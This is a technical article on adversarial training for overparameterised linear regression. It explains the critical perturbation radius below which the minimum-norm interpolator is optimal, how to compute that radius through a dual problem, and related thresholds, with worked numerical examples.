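# The abrupt transition to interpolation in adversarial training: the critical perturbation size, its scaling and its consequences for robustness

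## Adversarial training, perturbation size and exact fitting

Adversarial training fits a predictive model on the assumption that someone will tamper with its inputs. It minimises the model's error on the worst version of each training input that an adversary could make by shifting it up to a fixed distance, the perturbation radius δ, whereas ordinary training uses the inputs unchanged. Researchers use it mostly on neural networks that classify images, where a shift too small for a person to notice can change the network's output. It also applies to linear regression.

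When a linear model has more features than training samples, adversarial training with a large radius leaves some error on the training data. The error falls as the radius shrinks, reaches exactly zero at a radius still greater than zero, and stays there for every smaller radius. Ridge regression and the Lasso, the two standard methods for limiting a linear model's coefficients, by contrast add a penalty on coefficient size with a strength λ that the user sets. Their training error is positive for every positive λ and reaches zero only in the limit as λ goes to zero. Adversarial training can therefore fit the training data exactly at a nonzero radius, although it looks like another way to stop a model from following its data too closely.

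### The training problem

The data are n samples. Sample i has p features, which form a vector $x_i$, and a label $y_i$, the number to predict. A linear model predicts $x_i^\top\beta$, where β holds one coefficient per feature, and the label minus the prediction is the residual. Least squares chooses β to minimise the mean squared residual. Adversarial training first lets an adversary who knows β add a perturbation $\Delta x_i$ to every input:

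$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\Delta x_i\|\le\delta}\bigl(y_i-(x_i+\Delta x_i)^\top\beta\bigr)^2 .$$

The attack is the maximization inside the sum, and training is the minimization outside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out this min-max form for neural networks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and trace such formulations back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Both problems are hard to solve for a neural network, but in linear regression the attack can be solved exactly.

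For example, let β = (3, −4) and x = (2, 1), so that the prediction is 6 − 4 = 2, and let the label be 2.5. The residual is 0.5. If the adversary can move each feature by at most 0.1, the worst shift lowers the first feature to 1.9 and raises the second to 1.1. The prediction drops to 5.7 − 4.4 = 1.3, the residual grows to 1.2, and the squared error rises from 0.25 to 1.44. If 0.1 instead limits the straight-line length of the shift, the worst shift is (−0.06, 0.08), the prediction drops only to 1.5, and the squared error is 1.

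The two limits correspond to two norms, that is, two measures of the size of a vector. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest coordinate in absolute value and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, hence the names ℓ∞ attack and ℓ2 attack. Every norm on the inputs has a dual norm, which measures the coefficients:

$$\|\beta\|_* = \max_{\|x\|\le 1}|\beta^\top x| .$$

The dual norm of the coefficients is the largest change in the prediction that a shift of size one can cause. For ℓ∞ attacks it is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 3 + 4 = 7 in the example. For ℓ2 attacks it is the ℓ2 norm again, which is 5. Multiplying each by 0.1 gives the two drops in the prediction, 0.7 and 0.5.

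With two features, the damage is modest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the damage grows with the number of features, because many tiny changes add up. With 1,000 features and coefficients of average size 0.1, an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1 moves the prediction by 10.

### Exact fits and the smallest of them

The inputs form the rows of an n × p matrix X, and the labels form a vector y. A coefficient vector β that satisfies Xβ = y fits every training label exactly and is called an interpolator. An interpolator exists for any labels if X has full row rank, which means that no sample's feature vector is a weighted sum of the others. Two samples with identical features violate this condition, and no linear model can fit both if their labels differ. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) note in *Surprises in High-Dimensional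 Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that full row rank is the generic case once p exceeds n.

When p exceeds n, if one exact fit exists, infinitely many do, because β can move in p − n independent directions without changing any training prediction. These directions span the null space of X, and *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) states that exact fitting determines the coefficients only up to that space. For example, the coefficients (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5) all fit a single sample with features (1, 2) and label 5. Among all exact fits to this sample, (1, 2) has the smallest ℓ2 norm and uses both features, while (0, 2.5) has the smallest ℓ1 norm and uses only the second. In general, the minimum-ℓ2 fit has the closed form $X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$, while the minimum-ℓ1 fit generally has no closed form and may not be unique.

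An interpolator fits the training data exactly, so every residual is zero before the attack. An attack of radius δ increases the size of each residual to δ‖β‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the dual norm, so the adversarial training error is δ²‖β‖\*². At δ = 0, all interpolators have the same error. For any positive δ, the minimum-norm interpolator, which has the smallest dual norm, has the lowest error among interpolators. It minimizes the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 attacks and the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks.

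When the radius is large enough, a model with smaller coefficients and some ordinary training error does better against the adversary than an exact fit. The interpolation threshold, written δ̄, is the largest radius at which the minimum-norm interpolator is still optimal. Above it, no other interpolator is optimal either, since all of them do at least as badly under attack, so the optimal model has positive training error.

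### Why minimum-norm interpolators matter

Minimum-norm interpolators were already widely studied before anyone connected them with adversarial training, partly because a common algorithm produces them without any explicit constraint on the norm. Gradient descent on the least-squares error, started from β = 0, converges to the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator. Hastie and colleagues show this in a few lines. Every update adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to β, so β stays in the span of those inputs, which contains only one exact fit.

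Another reason is double descent. Textbooks teach that test error, the error on new data, first falls and then rises as a model gains parameters. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that it can fall a second time. They fitted a model with a growing number of random features to 10,000 images of handwritten digits, choosing the smallest-norm solution whenever several fitted equally well. Test error peaked when the number of features equalled the number of images, and the model then had no predictive ability. With more features, it improved until it beat the best of the smaller models. Belkin and colleagues suggest that this happens because a larger set of candidate fits contains exact fits of smaller norm, which are smoother functions.

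Linear regression shows the same curve in a formula. For independent features of unit variance, noise variance σ², a true coefficient vector of length r and a ratio γ = p/n, Hastie and colleagues prove that the error of the minimum-ℓ2-norm solution, beyond the unavoidable noise, tends to

$$\sigma^2\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\ \text{ for }\gamma<1,\qquad r^2\Bigl(1-\frac1\gamma\Bigr)+\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}\ \text{ for }\gamma>1 .$$

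Both expressions diverge at γ = 1, where the model has just enough freedom to fit the sample and is therefore extremely sensitive to noise (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The noise term falls from 10σ² at p = 1.1n to σ² at p = 2n. The first term rises, because the fit recovers less of the true coefficients as features are added. In this model a well-tuned ridge regression always predicts better than the interpolator, so exact fitting is not good in itself. The ranking can change when a few hidden variables drive all the features. Hastie and colleagues find that in that case, with enough features, the best ridge penalty shrinks to zero.

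Benign overfitting is the stronger claim that a model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens for the ℓ2 interpolator in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*. Roughly, the data must have far more low-variance directions than samples. The model can then use those directions to fit the label noise, with little effect on new predictions.

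Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, extend the benign overfitting result to minimum-ℓp-norm interpolation for every exponent p > 1 and to a broad class of non-Gaussian inputs, but they also prove that it can fail for ℓ1. With features that take two opposite values at random, and suitable noise, the excess error of the ℓ1 interpolator grows at least like σ² log n with a probability that does not vanish. Earlier positive results for ℓ1 had relied on Gaussian inputs. Because ℓ∞ adversarial training returns the ℓ1 interpolator at every radius up to δ̄, a small radius gives no protection against the noise in such a case.

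### Two thresholds

The "interpolation threshold" in the double descent literature is easy to confuse with δ̄. Belkin and colleagues use the term for a number of parameters, as does *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), where it means the model capacity at which training error first reaches zero. In linear regression, that point is p = n. Hastie and colleagues also call it the interpolation boundary, which is a more convenient name when also discussing a radius.

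A linear model can fit typical noisy labels exactly only once the number of features p reaches the number of samples n. With 60 samples and 40 features, no coefficient vector fits them exactly, whatever the radius. With 60 samples and 200 features, exact fits exist, and adversarial training selects one when the radius δ is below δ̄ but leaves some training error when δ is above it. Because δ̄ depends on the data matrix, adding features at a fixed radius can raise δ̄ past that radius, and the training error then drops to zero. On a plot of training error against the number of features, this drop looks much like crossing p = n, but it occurs where exact fits already exist.

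### How the result emerged

Ribeiro and Schön (2022) laid the groundwork in April 2022 with *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, which showed that adversarial training in linear regression can be rewritten as a convex problem, where every local minimum is global. They used this form to point out similarities with methods that shrink coefficients.

Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) reported the abrupt drop a month later in a preprint, *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*. They saw it in simulated data and in wheat genetics, and stated a theorem that if X has full row rank, there is a positive threshold below which the minimum-norm interpolator solves the adversarial problem, for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. They gave only lower bounds for this threshold, the simplest being the smallest nonzero entry of X in absolute value, and noted that the true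 threshold was often higher in their experiments.

That simple bound does not hold in general. Consider three samples with features (1, 1, −1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1, −1), all with label 1. Every entry has absolute value 1, so the bound implies an exact fit for any ℓ∞ radius below 1. If all the coefficients are zero, perturbations do not change the predictions, and the adversarial training error is 1 at any radius. The exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (1, 1, 1, 0), which has norm 3; adding up the three predictions shows that no exact fit can have a smaller one. At radius 0.5 its adversarial training error is (0.5 × 3)² = 2.25, which is greater than 1, so the optimum there cannot be an exact fit. The theorem itself still holds, because a later proof establishes it in a different way.

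That proof is in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023). It replaces the bounds with the exact threshold, δ̄, which can be computed from X and y by solving one auxiliary optimisation problem. It also strengthens the statement to an equivalence, so the minimum-norm interpolator solves the adversarial problem for a positive radius if and only if that radius is at most δ̄. The result holds for any norm on the perturbations, though Ribeiro and colleagues study ℓ2 and ℓ∞ most closely.

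Later work by the same group has mostly aimed to make the method usable. General-purpose solvers are slow on problems with many features, so *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) develops dedicated ones. On the wheat data, these finished in under five minutes, while a standard convex solver had not converged after a day. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends the approach to kernel methods, which use the techniques of linear regression to fit nonlinear functions.

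## The adversarial loss and its corner at zero error

The abrupt transition comes from the shape of the training objective near an exact fit. Solving the adversary's problem and substituting the solution into the objective leaves a function of β alone, which has a corner wherever a residual is zero.

### The worst perturbation of one sample

Let $r_i=y_i-x_i^\top\beta$ be the residual of sample i. A perturbation $\Delta x_i$ changes it to $r_i-\Delta x_i^\top\beta$, so the adversary affects the error only through one number, the change in the prediction $\Delta x_i^\top\beta$. Hölder's inequality limits that number:

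$$|\Delta x_i^\top\beta|\le\|\Delta x_i\|\,\|\beta\|_*\le\delta\|\beta\|_* .$$

Textbooks usually state the inequality for an ℓp norm paired with an ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For a general norm, it follows from the definition of the dual norm by rescaling.

Ribeiro and Schön also give, for each ℓp norm, an allowed perturbation that reaches the limit. In an ℓ∞ attack, the adversary moves every feature by the full δ, up where the coefficient is positive and down where it is negative. Each feature adds δ|βⱼ| to the prediction, for a total of δ‖β‖₁. In an ℓ2 attack, the adversary moves the input a distance δ along β, which adds δ‖β‖₂. For exponents in between, the shift of feature j is proportional to sign(βⱼ)|βⱼ|^(q/p). Ribeiro and Schön point out that the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on neural networks, applies the ℓ∞ construction to a linear approximation of the network.

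Reversing the shift lowers the prediction by the same amount, so the adversary can choose any change between −δ‖β‖\* and δ‖β‖\*. The squared error is largest at the end of this interval that pushes the residual further from zero:

$$\max_{\|\Delta x_i\|\le\delta}(r_i-\Delta x_i^\top\beta)^2=\bigl(|r_i|+\delta\|\beta\|_*\bigr)^2 .$$

For the earlier ℓ∞ example this gives (0.5 + 0.7)² = 1.44. The adversary perturbs each sample separately, so the full objective is the average

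$$R(\beta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(|r_i|+\delta\|\beta\|_*\bigr)^2 .$$

The worst shift depends on β and the sign of the residual, but not on the input or the size of the residual. All samples whose labels the model underestimates can therefore receive the same shift, and all samples whose labels it overestimates can receive the opposite shift.

Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) prove that the reduction to two opposite shifts holds beyond the squared loss, for every convex loss that meets a mild continuity condition, including the usual losses for classification. The radius can also vary between samples. In *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) let the adversary divide a total budget among the samples, so that sample i contributes $(|r_i|+t_i\|\beta\|_*)^2$, where $t_i$ is the share that the adversary assigns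 to it.

### Three terms, one of them with a corner

Multiplying out the square gives

$$R(\beta)=\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2\;+\;\frac{2\delta\|\beta\|_*}{n}\sum_i|r_i|\;+\;\delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary training error. The last term penalizes the size of the coefficients, and for ℓ2 attacks it equals the ridge penalty with λ = δ². The middle term, which multiplies the norm of the coefficients by the absolute residuals, does not appear in ridge regression.

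The middle term never exceeds the sum of the other two, because 2ab ≤ a² + b², so the adversarial error is always between one and two times that sum. Ribeiro and Schön use the same inequality to estimate the error under attack on new data. Near an exact fit, however, knowing the error to within a factor of two is a poor guide to where the minimum lies.

This is because the two kinds of term shrink at different rates as a residual approaches zero. Suppose δ‖β‖\* is fixed at 0.7 and one sample's residual grows from 0 to 0.01. Its squared residual grows by 0.0001, while its middle term grows by 2 × 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.014, 140 times as much. Halving the residual halves the middle term but quarters the squared residual, so the ratio keeps growing as the residual shrinks.

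Each of the two extreme shifts gives a parabola in the residual $r$, $(r+c)^2$ or $(r-c)^2$ with $c=\delta\|\beta\|_*$, and the adversary always picks the higher one. The parabolas cross at $r=0$, where their slopes are $2c$ and $-2c$, so the loss has a V-shaped bottom, whereas an ordinary squared loss is flat there.

Because the squared loss is flat at zero error, ridge regression and the Lasso do not fit the training data exactly when the penalty weight λ is positive. To see this, shrink all the coefficients of the minimum-norm interpolator $\hat\beta$ by a small fraction t. The predictions shrink by the same fraction, so residual i becomes $t\,y_i$ and the training error rises from zero to t² times the mean squared label. The penalty falls by about 2tλ‖β̂‖₂² for ridge regression and by tλ‖β̂‖₁ for the Lasso. However small λ is, this decrease is proportional to t and so exceeds the increase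 in training error, which is proportional to t², once t is small enough.

In adversarial training, the same shrinkage changes the objective at the initial rate

$$2\delta\|\hat\beta\|_*\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i|y_i|-\delta\|\hat\beta\|_*\Bigr).$$

Now the increase in loss from the errors is also proportional to t, and shrinking the interpolator lowers the loss only if δ‖β̂‖\* exceeds the mean absolute label. The increase is proportional to δ and the decrease from the smaller norm is proportional to δ², so below some radius δ the increase is larger. In the earlier example with three samples, all labels are 1 and the interpolator has ℓ1 norm 3, so shrinking lowers the loss once δ exceeds 1/3.

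Uniform shrinkage is only one way to move away from the exact fit, so the test gives an upper bound on the interpolation threshold δ̄. Testing another direction might give a smaller upper bound.

### A single sample

With one sample there is essentially only one direction to check, and Ribeiro and colleagues work this case out in their 2022 preprint. Take an ℓ2 attack, a label y = 1 and an input x of length 1. Any part of β perpendicular to x increases the norm without changing the prediction, so the best β is a multiple ax of the input. The prediction is then a, and the square root of the loss is

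$$|1-a|+\delta|a| .$$

This function has three linear pieces, which meet at a = 0 and a = 1. For every positive radius, it decreases when a < 0 and increases when a > 1. Between the two points its slope is δ − 1, so only the middle piece can switch between decreasing and increasing as δ changes.

| Radius δ | Value at a = 0 | Value at a = 0.5 | Value at a = 1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | a = 1, the exact fit |
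| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | every a from 0 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | a = 0, the zero model |

Squaring the function does not move its minimum. As δ rises past 1, the solution jumps from the exact fit to the model that ignores the input. Ridge regression on the same sample gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which decreases smoothly from 1 as λ increases from zero. For an input x of another length, the jump happens at δ = ‖x‖₂ for any nonzero label.

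Ribeiro and colleagues use this picture to explain abrupt transitions in general. The corner carries over to larger datasets, but the jump all the way to zero may not, because with several samples the model can give up one exact fit while keeping another.

### Exact penalty functions

The same corner has long been used in optimisation. To minimise a function subject to a constraint, one can drop the constraint and add a penalty for violating it. *Path Following in the Exact Penalty Method of Convex Programming* (Zhou and Lange, 2012) explains that a squared penalty recovers the constrained solution only in the limit of an infinite weight, whereas an absolute-value penalty recovers it at a finite weight. Penalties that work at a finite weight are called exact.

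Nocedal and Wright's textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* gives the one-variable example of minimising x subject to x ≥ 1. The penalised function is x plus μ times the shortfall below 1. Below 1, each unit decrease in x lowers the first term by 1 and raises the penalty by μ, so the minimum is exactly at x = 1 when μ > 1. When μ < 1, the function keeps falling as x decreases, so it has no minimum.

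In general, the weight has to exceed the largest Lagrange multiplier in absolute value. A constraint's multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable objective value changes when the constraint shifts slightly, so it measures how much a small violation would improve the objective. Zhou and Lange state that, for convex problems under standard conditions and with a weight above this threshold, a point minimises the penalised function if and only if it solves the constrained problem.

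A smooth penalty generally cannot do this. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) explains that such a penalty has zero slope at the constrained solution, so that solution can minimise the sum only if the original function is also level there, which is usually false. In regression, the original function is the norm of the coefficients, which is level only at β = 0. This applies to ridge regression, which amounts to a squared penalty on the residuals with weight 1/λ.

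Minimum-norm interpolation is also a constrained problem: minimise ‖β‖\* subject to every residual being zero. Its absolute-value version is

$$G(\beta)=\|\beta\|_*+\frac{1}{n\delta}\sum_{i=1}^n|r_i| .$$

The minimum-norm interpolator solves the adversarial training problem exactly when it minimises G. This follows from the closed form and the fact that the mean of a set of squares equals the square of their mean plus their variance:

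$$R(\beta)=\delta^2G(\beta)^2+\operatorname{Var}\bigl(|r_1|,\dots,|r_n|\bigr).$$

At an exact fit the variance is zero, its minimum. If the interpolator also minimises G, it minimises both terms and therefore R.

Conversely, if another coefficient vector has a smaller G than the interpolator, the interpolator does not minimise R. Moving a small fraction t of the way towards that vector lowers the first term at least in proportion to t, because G is convex. The residuals start at zero and grow in proportion to t, so the variance grows only like t², and for small t the total falls. Ribeiro and colleagues prove their 2023 theorem with subgradients, which generalise slopes to functions with corners. Their optimality condition at the interpolator is the same as the one for G.

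Up to a factor of δ, G is also the adversarial training error when the loss is the absolute residual instead of its square, so training with either loss returns the interpolator at the same radii.

The residuals in G have weight 1/(nδ), so the penalty for missing a label increases as the radius δ decreases. The threshold δ̄ is the radius at which this weight equals the largest multiplier. At δ̄, the interpolator is still optimal, but other solutions may also attain the minimum, as on the flat segment of the one-sample example.

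Consider an ℓ2 attack on two samples whose inputs x₁ and x₂ are perpendicular and of length 1, with labels 1 and 2. The minimum-norm interpolator is x₁ + 2x₂, with norm √5 ≈ 2.24. Predicting a small amount ε below the first label reduces the norm by about 0.45ε, and doing the same for the second reduces it by about 0.89ε. These two rates are the multipliers. Each miss also adds ε/(2δ) to G, so the exact fit still minimizes G as long as 1/(2δ) is at least 0.89, which holds for a radius δ up to about 0.56.

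Just above that radius, missing the label lowers the loss only for the second sample. At δ = 0.6 the solution still fits the first label exactly but misses the second by about 0.15, which gives a training error of about 0.011. The coefficients do not all reach zero until δ is about 0.75. In this example the training error rises continuously from zero, rather than jumping as it does in the one-sample case.

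## The exact threshold and how to compute it

Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave an exact formula for the interpolation threshold δ̄ that depends only on the number of samples and the largest multiplier. This multiplier is the largest reduction in the model's norm, per unit of error, from allowing a small error on one label.

### The dual vector

Together the multipliers form the dual vector α̂, which has one entry per sample, whereas β has one per feature. It solves a maximisation problem, the dual of minimum-norm interpolation:

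$$\max_{\alpha}\ \alpha^\top y\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|X^\top\alpha\|\le 1 .$$

The constraint uses the norm that bounds the attack, which is ℓ2 for ℓ2 attacks and ℓ∞ for ℓ∞ attacks.

To see what this problem has to do with interpolation, take any α that satisfies the constraint and any β that fits the data exactly. Since y = Xβ,

$$\alpha^\top y=(X^\top\alpha)^\top\beta\le\|X^\top\alpha\|\,\|\beta\|_*\le\|\beta\|_* .$$

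Every allowed α therefore gives a lower bound on the norm of every exact fit. By convex duality, the largest of these bounds, α̂ᵀy, equals ‖β̂‖\*, the norm of the minimum-norm interpolator.

This also explains why the entries of α̂ are rates of change. The constraint does not involve the labels, so α̂ still satisfies it if label i rises by a small amount ε, and the norm of the new interpolator is therefore at least ‖β̂‖\* + εα̂ᵢ. When α̂ is the only solution of the dual problem, the norm increases by εα̂ᵢ to first order. In the earlier example with two perpendicular inputs of length 1 and labels 1 and 2, α̂ is (1, 2)/√5, or about (0.45, 0.89). Raising the second label from 2 to 2.01 raises the norm from 2.236 to 2.245, an increase of about 0.89 × 0.01.

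### The theorem and its proof

Ribeiro and colleagues assume that X has full row rank. Their theorem states that the minimum-norm interpolator solves the adversarial training problem if and only if

$$0<\delta\le\bar\delta=\frac{1}{n\,\max_i|\hat\alpha_i|} .$$

The factor n appears because the training objective averages the loss over all n samples. Failing to fit one label adds only 1/n of that sample's extra loss to the objective, while a smaller norm lowers the loss on every sample.

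The proof uses subgradients. A subgradient of a convex function at a point is the slope of a plane that touches the function there and never rises above it. A convex function has one subgradient where it is smooth and many at a corner. A point is a minimum exactly when zero is a subgradient there, which means that one of the touching planes is horizontal.

The adversarial objective is the average of the squares of |yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ| + δ‖β‖\*. At the interpolator β̂ every residual is zero, so each absolute residual has a corner there. Its subgradients are ρᵢxᵢ, where ρᵢ can be any number from −1 to 1. The subgradients of the norm at β̂ are the vectors g that satisfy ‖g‖ ≤ 1 and gᵀβ̂ = ‖β̂‖\*. Each of the squared quantities has the value δ‖β̂‖\*, so the chain rule gives the subgradients of the whole objective:

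$$2\delta\|\hat\beta\|_*\Bigl(\frac1n X^\top\rho+\delta g\Bigr),\qquad |\rho_i|\le 1 .$$

If the labels are not all zero, the factor in front is positive. The interpolator is then optimal exactly when some choice of ρ and g makes the bracket zero, which requires

$$g=X^\top\alpha\quad\text{with}\quad\alpha=-\frac{\rho}{n\delta} .$$

Because each ρᵢ lies between −1 and 1, the entries of this α can be at most 1/(nδ) in absolute value.

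The vector g = Xᵀα is a subgradient of the norm at β̂ if it satisfies two conditions. The first, ‖g‖ ≤ 1, becomes ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1, which is the constraint of the dual problem. The second, gᵀβ̂ = ‖β̂‖\*, becomes αᵀy = ‖β̂‖\* because Xβ̂ = y, so α attains the dual maximum. Therefore α must be a solution of the dual problem whose entries are all at most 1/(nδ) in absolute value. Such a solution exists exactly when δ is at most 1/(n max|α̂ᵢ|).

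The claim in the published 2023 proof that every subgradient of the norm at β̂ has the form Xᵀα̂ is slightly too strong. If a feature is zero in every sample, Xᵀα̂ is zero in that position, but a subgradient of the ℓ1 norm can have any entry from −1 to 1 there. The theorem does not depend on the claim, because only subgradients of the form Xᵀα can cancel Xᵀρ. The 2026 proof by Stefansson and colleagues uses only this weaker fact.

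Stefansson and colleagues also show that the threshold stays the same when the adversary can move budget between samples, under a limit on the average of $t_i^s$ for some exponent s greater than 2, where $t_i$ is the radius at sample i. At an exact fit, the loss is ‖β̂‖\*² times the average of $t_i^2$, and only an equal split maximizes this loss under such a limit, so the adversary gains nothing by moving budget. At s = 2, all splits that use the full budget give the same loss at an exact fit, and the threshold is usually higher. This case is the square-root Lasso if the norm on the coefficients is ℓ1.

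### When the dual vector is not unique

The 2023 theorem refers to "the solution" of the dual problem, but there can be several, with different largest absolute entries. Stefansson and colleagues specify that the threshold comes from the solution whose largest absolute entry is smallest. The proof above gives the same answer, since it needs only one solution with small enough entries.

The choice of dual solution can greatly change the computed threshold. Consider ℓ∞ attacks on two samples with features (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, −0.5, 0), both with label 1. The minimum-norm interpolator is (1, 0, 0). The dual problem is to maximise α₁ + α₂ subject to |α₁ + α₂| ≤ 1 and |α₁ − α₂| ≤ 2. The maximum is 1, attained at every point on the segment from (1.5, −0.5) to (−0.5, 1.5). Using an endpoint gives an incorrect threshold of 1/(2 × 1.5) = 1/3. The correct threshold is 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1, which comes from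 the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), where the largest entry is as small as possible.

Many solvers for linear problems return an endpoint, so a program that inserts the solver's answer directly into the formula can report a third of the true threshold. Any optimal dual vector gives a radius at which the exact fit is still optimal, so a wrong choice can underestimate the threshold but never overestimate it.

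### Computing the threshold

For ℓ2 attacks the dual vector is unique and has a closed form, which Stefansson and colleagues derive from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Let K = XXᵀ be the n × n matrix of inner products between training inputs. Then

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{K^{-1}y}{\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \bar\delta=\frac{\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}}{n\,\max_i|(K^{-1}y)_i|} .$$

The numerator is the length of the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator XᵀK⁻¹y, a weighted sum of the training inputs in which sample i has weight (K⁻¹y)ᵢ. The denominator is n times the largest sample weight, so the threshold is small when the fit depends heavily on one sample.

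Computing it takes one system of n linear equations, however many features there are. In the wheat experiment of the 2022 preprint, with 252 training samples and up to 16,000 genetic features, the system has 252 equations. In the example with two perpendicular inputs, K is the identity matrix, so the weights are just the labels, 1 and 2, and the formula confirms the threshold found earlier:

$$\bar\delta=\frac{\sqrt5}{2\times 2}\approx 0.559 .$$

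The same example shows that another bound in the 2022 preprint is wrong. For ℓ2 attacks, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed expressing the inputs in an orthonormal basis of the space they span and taking the smallest nonzero entry. This was meant to give a tighter bound than the smallest nonzero entry of X. With the two inputs as the basis, the bound is 1, so an exact fit should be optimal at every radius below 1. At radius 0.8, however, the interpolator has an adversarial training error of 0.8² × 5 = 3.2, while setting all coefficients to zero gives 2.5, so the exact fit is not optimal.

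For ℓ∞ attacks there is generally no closed form, but the dual problem is a linear program, which standard software solves:

$$\max_\alpha\ \alpha^\top y\quad\text{subject to}\quad -1\le (X^\top\alpha)_j\le 1\ \text{ for every feature } j .$$

The linear program has n variables and two inequalities per feature, or 252 variables and 32,000 inequalities for the largest wheat problem. The allowed region has flat faces, so the solution may not be unique. Stefansson and colleagues therefore compute the threshold in two steps. They first find the maximum value v of αᵀy, and then minimise the largest absolute entry of α among the vectors that satisfy the same constraints and αᵀy = v. For ℓ∞ attacks the second step is also a linear program.

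The earlier example with three samples, features (1, 1, −1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1, −1) and labels all equal to 1, is small enough to solve by hand. The first three features give the constraints

$$\alpha_1+\alpha_2-\alpha_3\le 1,\qquad \alpha_1-\alpha_2+\alpha_3\le 1,\qquad -\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3\le 1 .$$

Adding these constraints gives α₁ + α₂ + α₃ ≤ 3, and only (1, 1, 1) reaches 3. This vector also satisfies the remaining constraints, so the threshold is 1/(3 × 1) = 1/3. Shrinking all coefficients uniformly already showed that the threshold is at most 1/3, and the dual vector shows that no other direction lowers the loss at a smaller perturbation size.

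Ribeiro and colleagues also give upper and lower bounds on the threshold, based on the singular values of X, for cases where even a linear program takes too much computation.

### The radius at which all coefficients are zero

At the other end of the range, a large enough radius makes it best to ignore the inputs altogether. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that β = 0 solves the adversarial training problem if and only if

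$$\delta\ge\delta_0=\frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1} .$$

This zero-solution radius needs no dual problem and no assumption about the rank of X. It follows from comparing what a small β gains and costs. To first order, moving from zero to β changes the objective by

$$\frac2n\Bigl(-y^\top X\beta+\delta\|y\|_1\|\beta\|_*\Bigr).$$

The first term is the improvement in fit, and the second is the loss added by the attack, which is absent at β = 0 because an adversary cannot affect a model that ignores its inputs. Because the objective is convex, it is enough to compare zero with small β. For a given ‖β‖\*, the largest value of yᵀXβ is ‖Xᵀy‖‖β‖\*, so some β improves on zero exactly when ‖Xᵀy‖ is greater than δ‖y‖₁.

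The formula also holds when there are more samples than features. Ribeiro and colleagues saw its effect in the 2022 preprint, before they had the formula, using data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. Under ℓ2 adversarial training, all ten coefficients dropped abruptly to zero at a radius of about 0.3, whereas the ridge coefficients shrank gradually.

In their 2024 work on solvers, Ribeiro and colleagues use the same result to choose a default radius. They replace the labels with random Gaussian noise many times, compute the zero-solution radius for each draw, and take the 95th percentile. If the real labels were pure noise of this kind, adversarial training at that radius would return the zero model about 95% of the time. The scale of the noise does not affect the radius because it cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

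The zero-solution radius δ₀ is at least δ̄. If it were smaller, the interpolator and the zero model would both be optimal at every radius between δ₀ and δ̄, which is impossible because the interpolator's adversarial error grows with δ while the zero model's stays constant. For the two perpendicular inputs with labels 1 and 2, Xᵀy has length √5 and the labels add up to 3, so δ₀ = √5/3 ≈ 0.745.

### What "abrupt" means

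Ribeiro and colleagues write that adversarial training "suddenly starts to interpolate the data". This description fits the single sample in their explanation, but with several samples the training error usually changes continuously. The two-sample example is simple enough to follow from δ̄ to δ₀.

Just above δ̄ the model still predicts the first label, 1, exactly. Its prediction b for the second label falls below 2 and minimises

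$$\tfrac12\Bigl[\delta^2(1+b^2)+\bigl(2-b+\delta\sqrt{1+b^2}\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

This holds up to a radius of about 0.719, where b has fallen to the cube root of 3, or about 1.44. Beyond that radius the model matches neither label, and both predictions reach zero at δ₀.

| Radius δ | Residual, label 1 | Residual, label 2 | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.559 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 0 | 0.0035 | 0.000006 |
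| 0.60 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.011 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.054 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.73 | 0.69 | 1.47 | 1.32 |
| 0.745 and above | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

On a linear scale, the training error rises gradually from zero at the threshold. The second residual grows roughly in proportion to δ − δ̄, at a rate of about 3.6, so the training error grows like 6.4(δ − δ̄)² and its slope is zero at δ̄. The steep rise comes much later, between δ = 0.719 and δ = 0.745, where the error goes from 0.16 to 2.5, which is 94% of the total increase.

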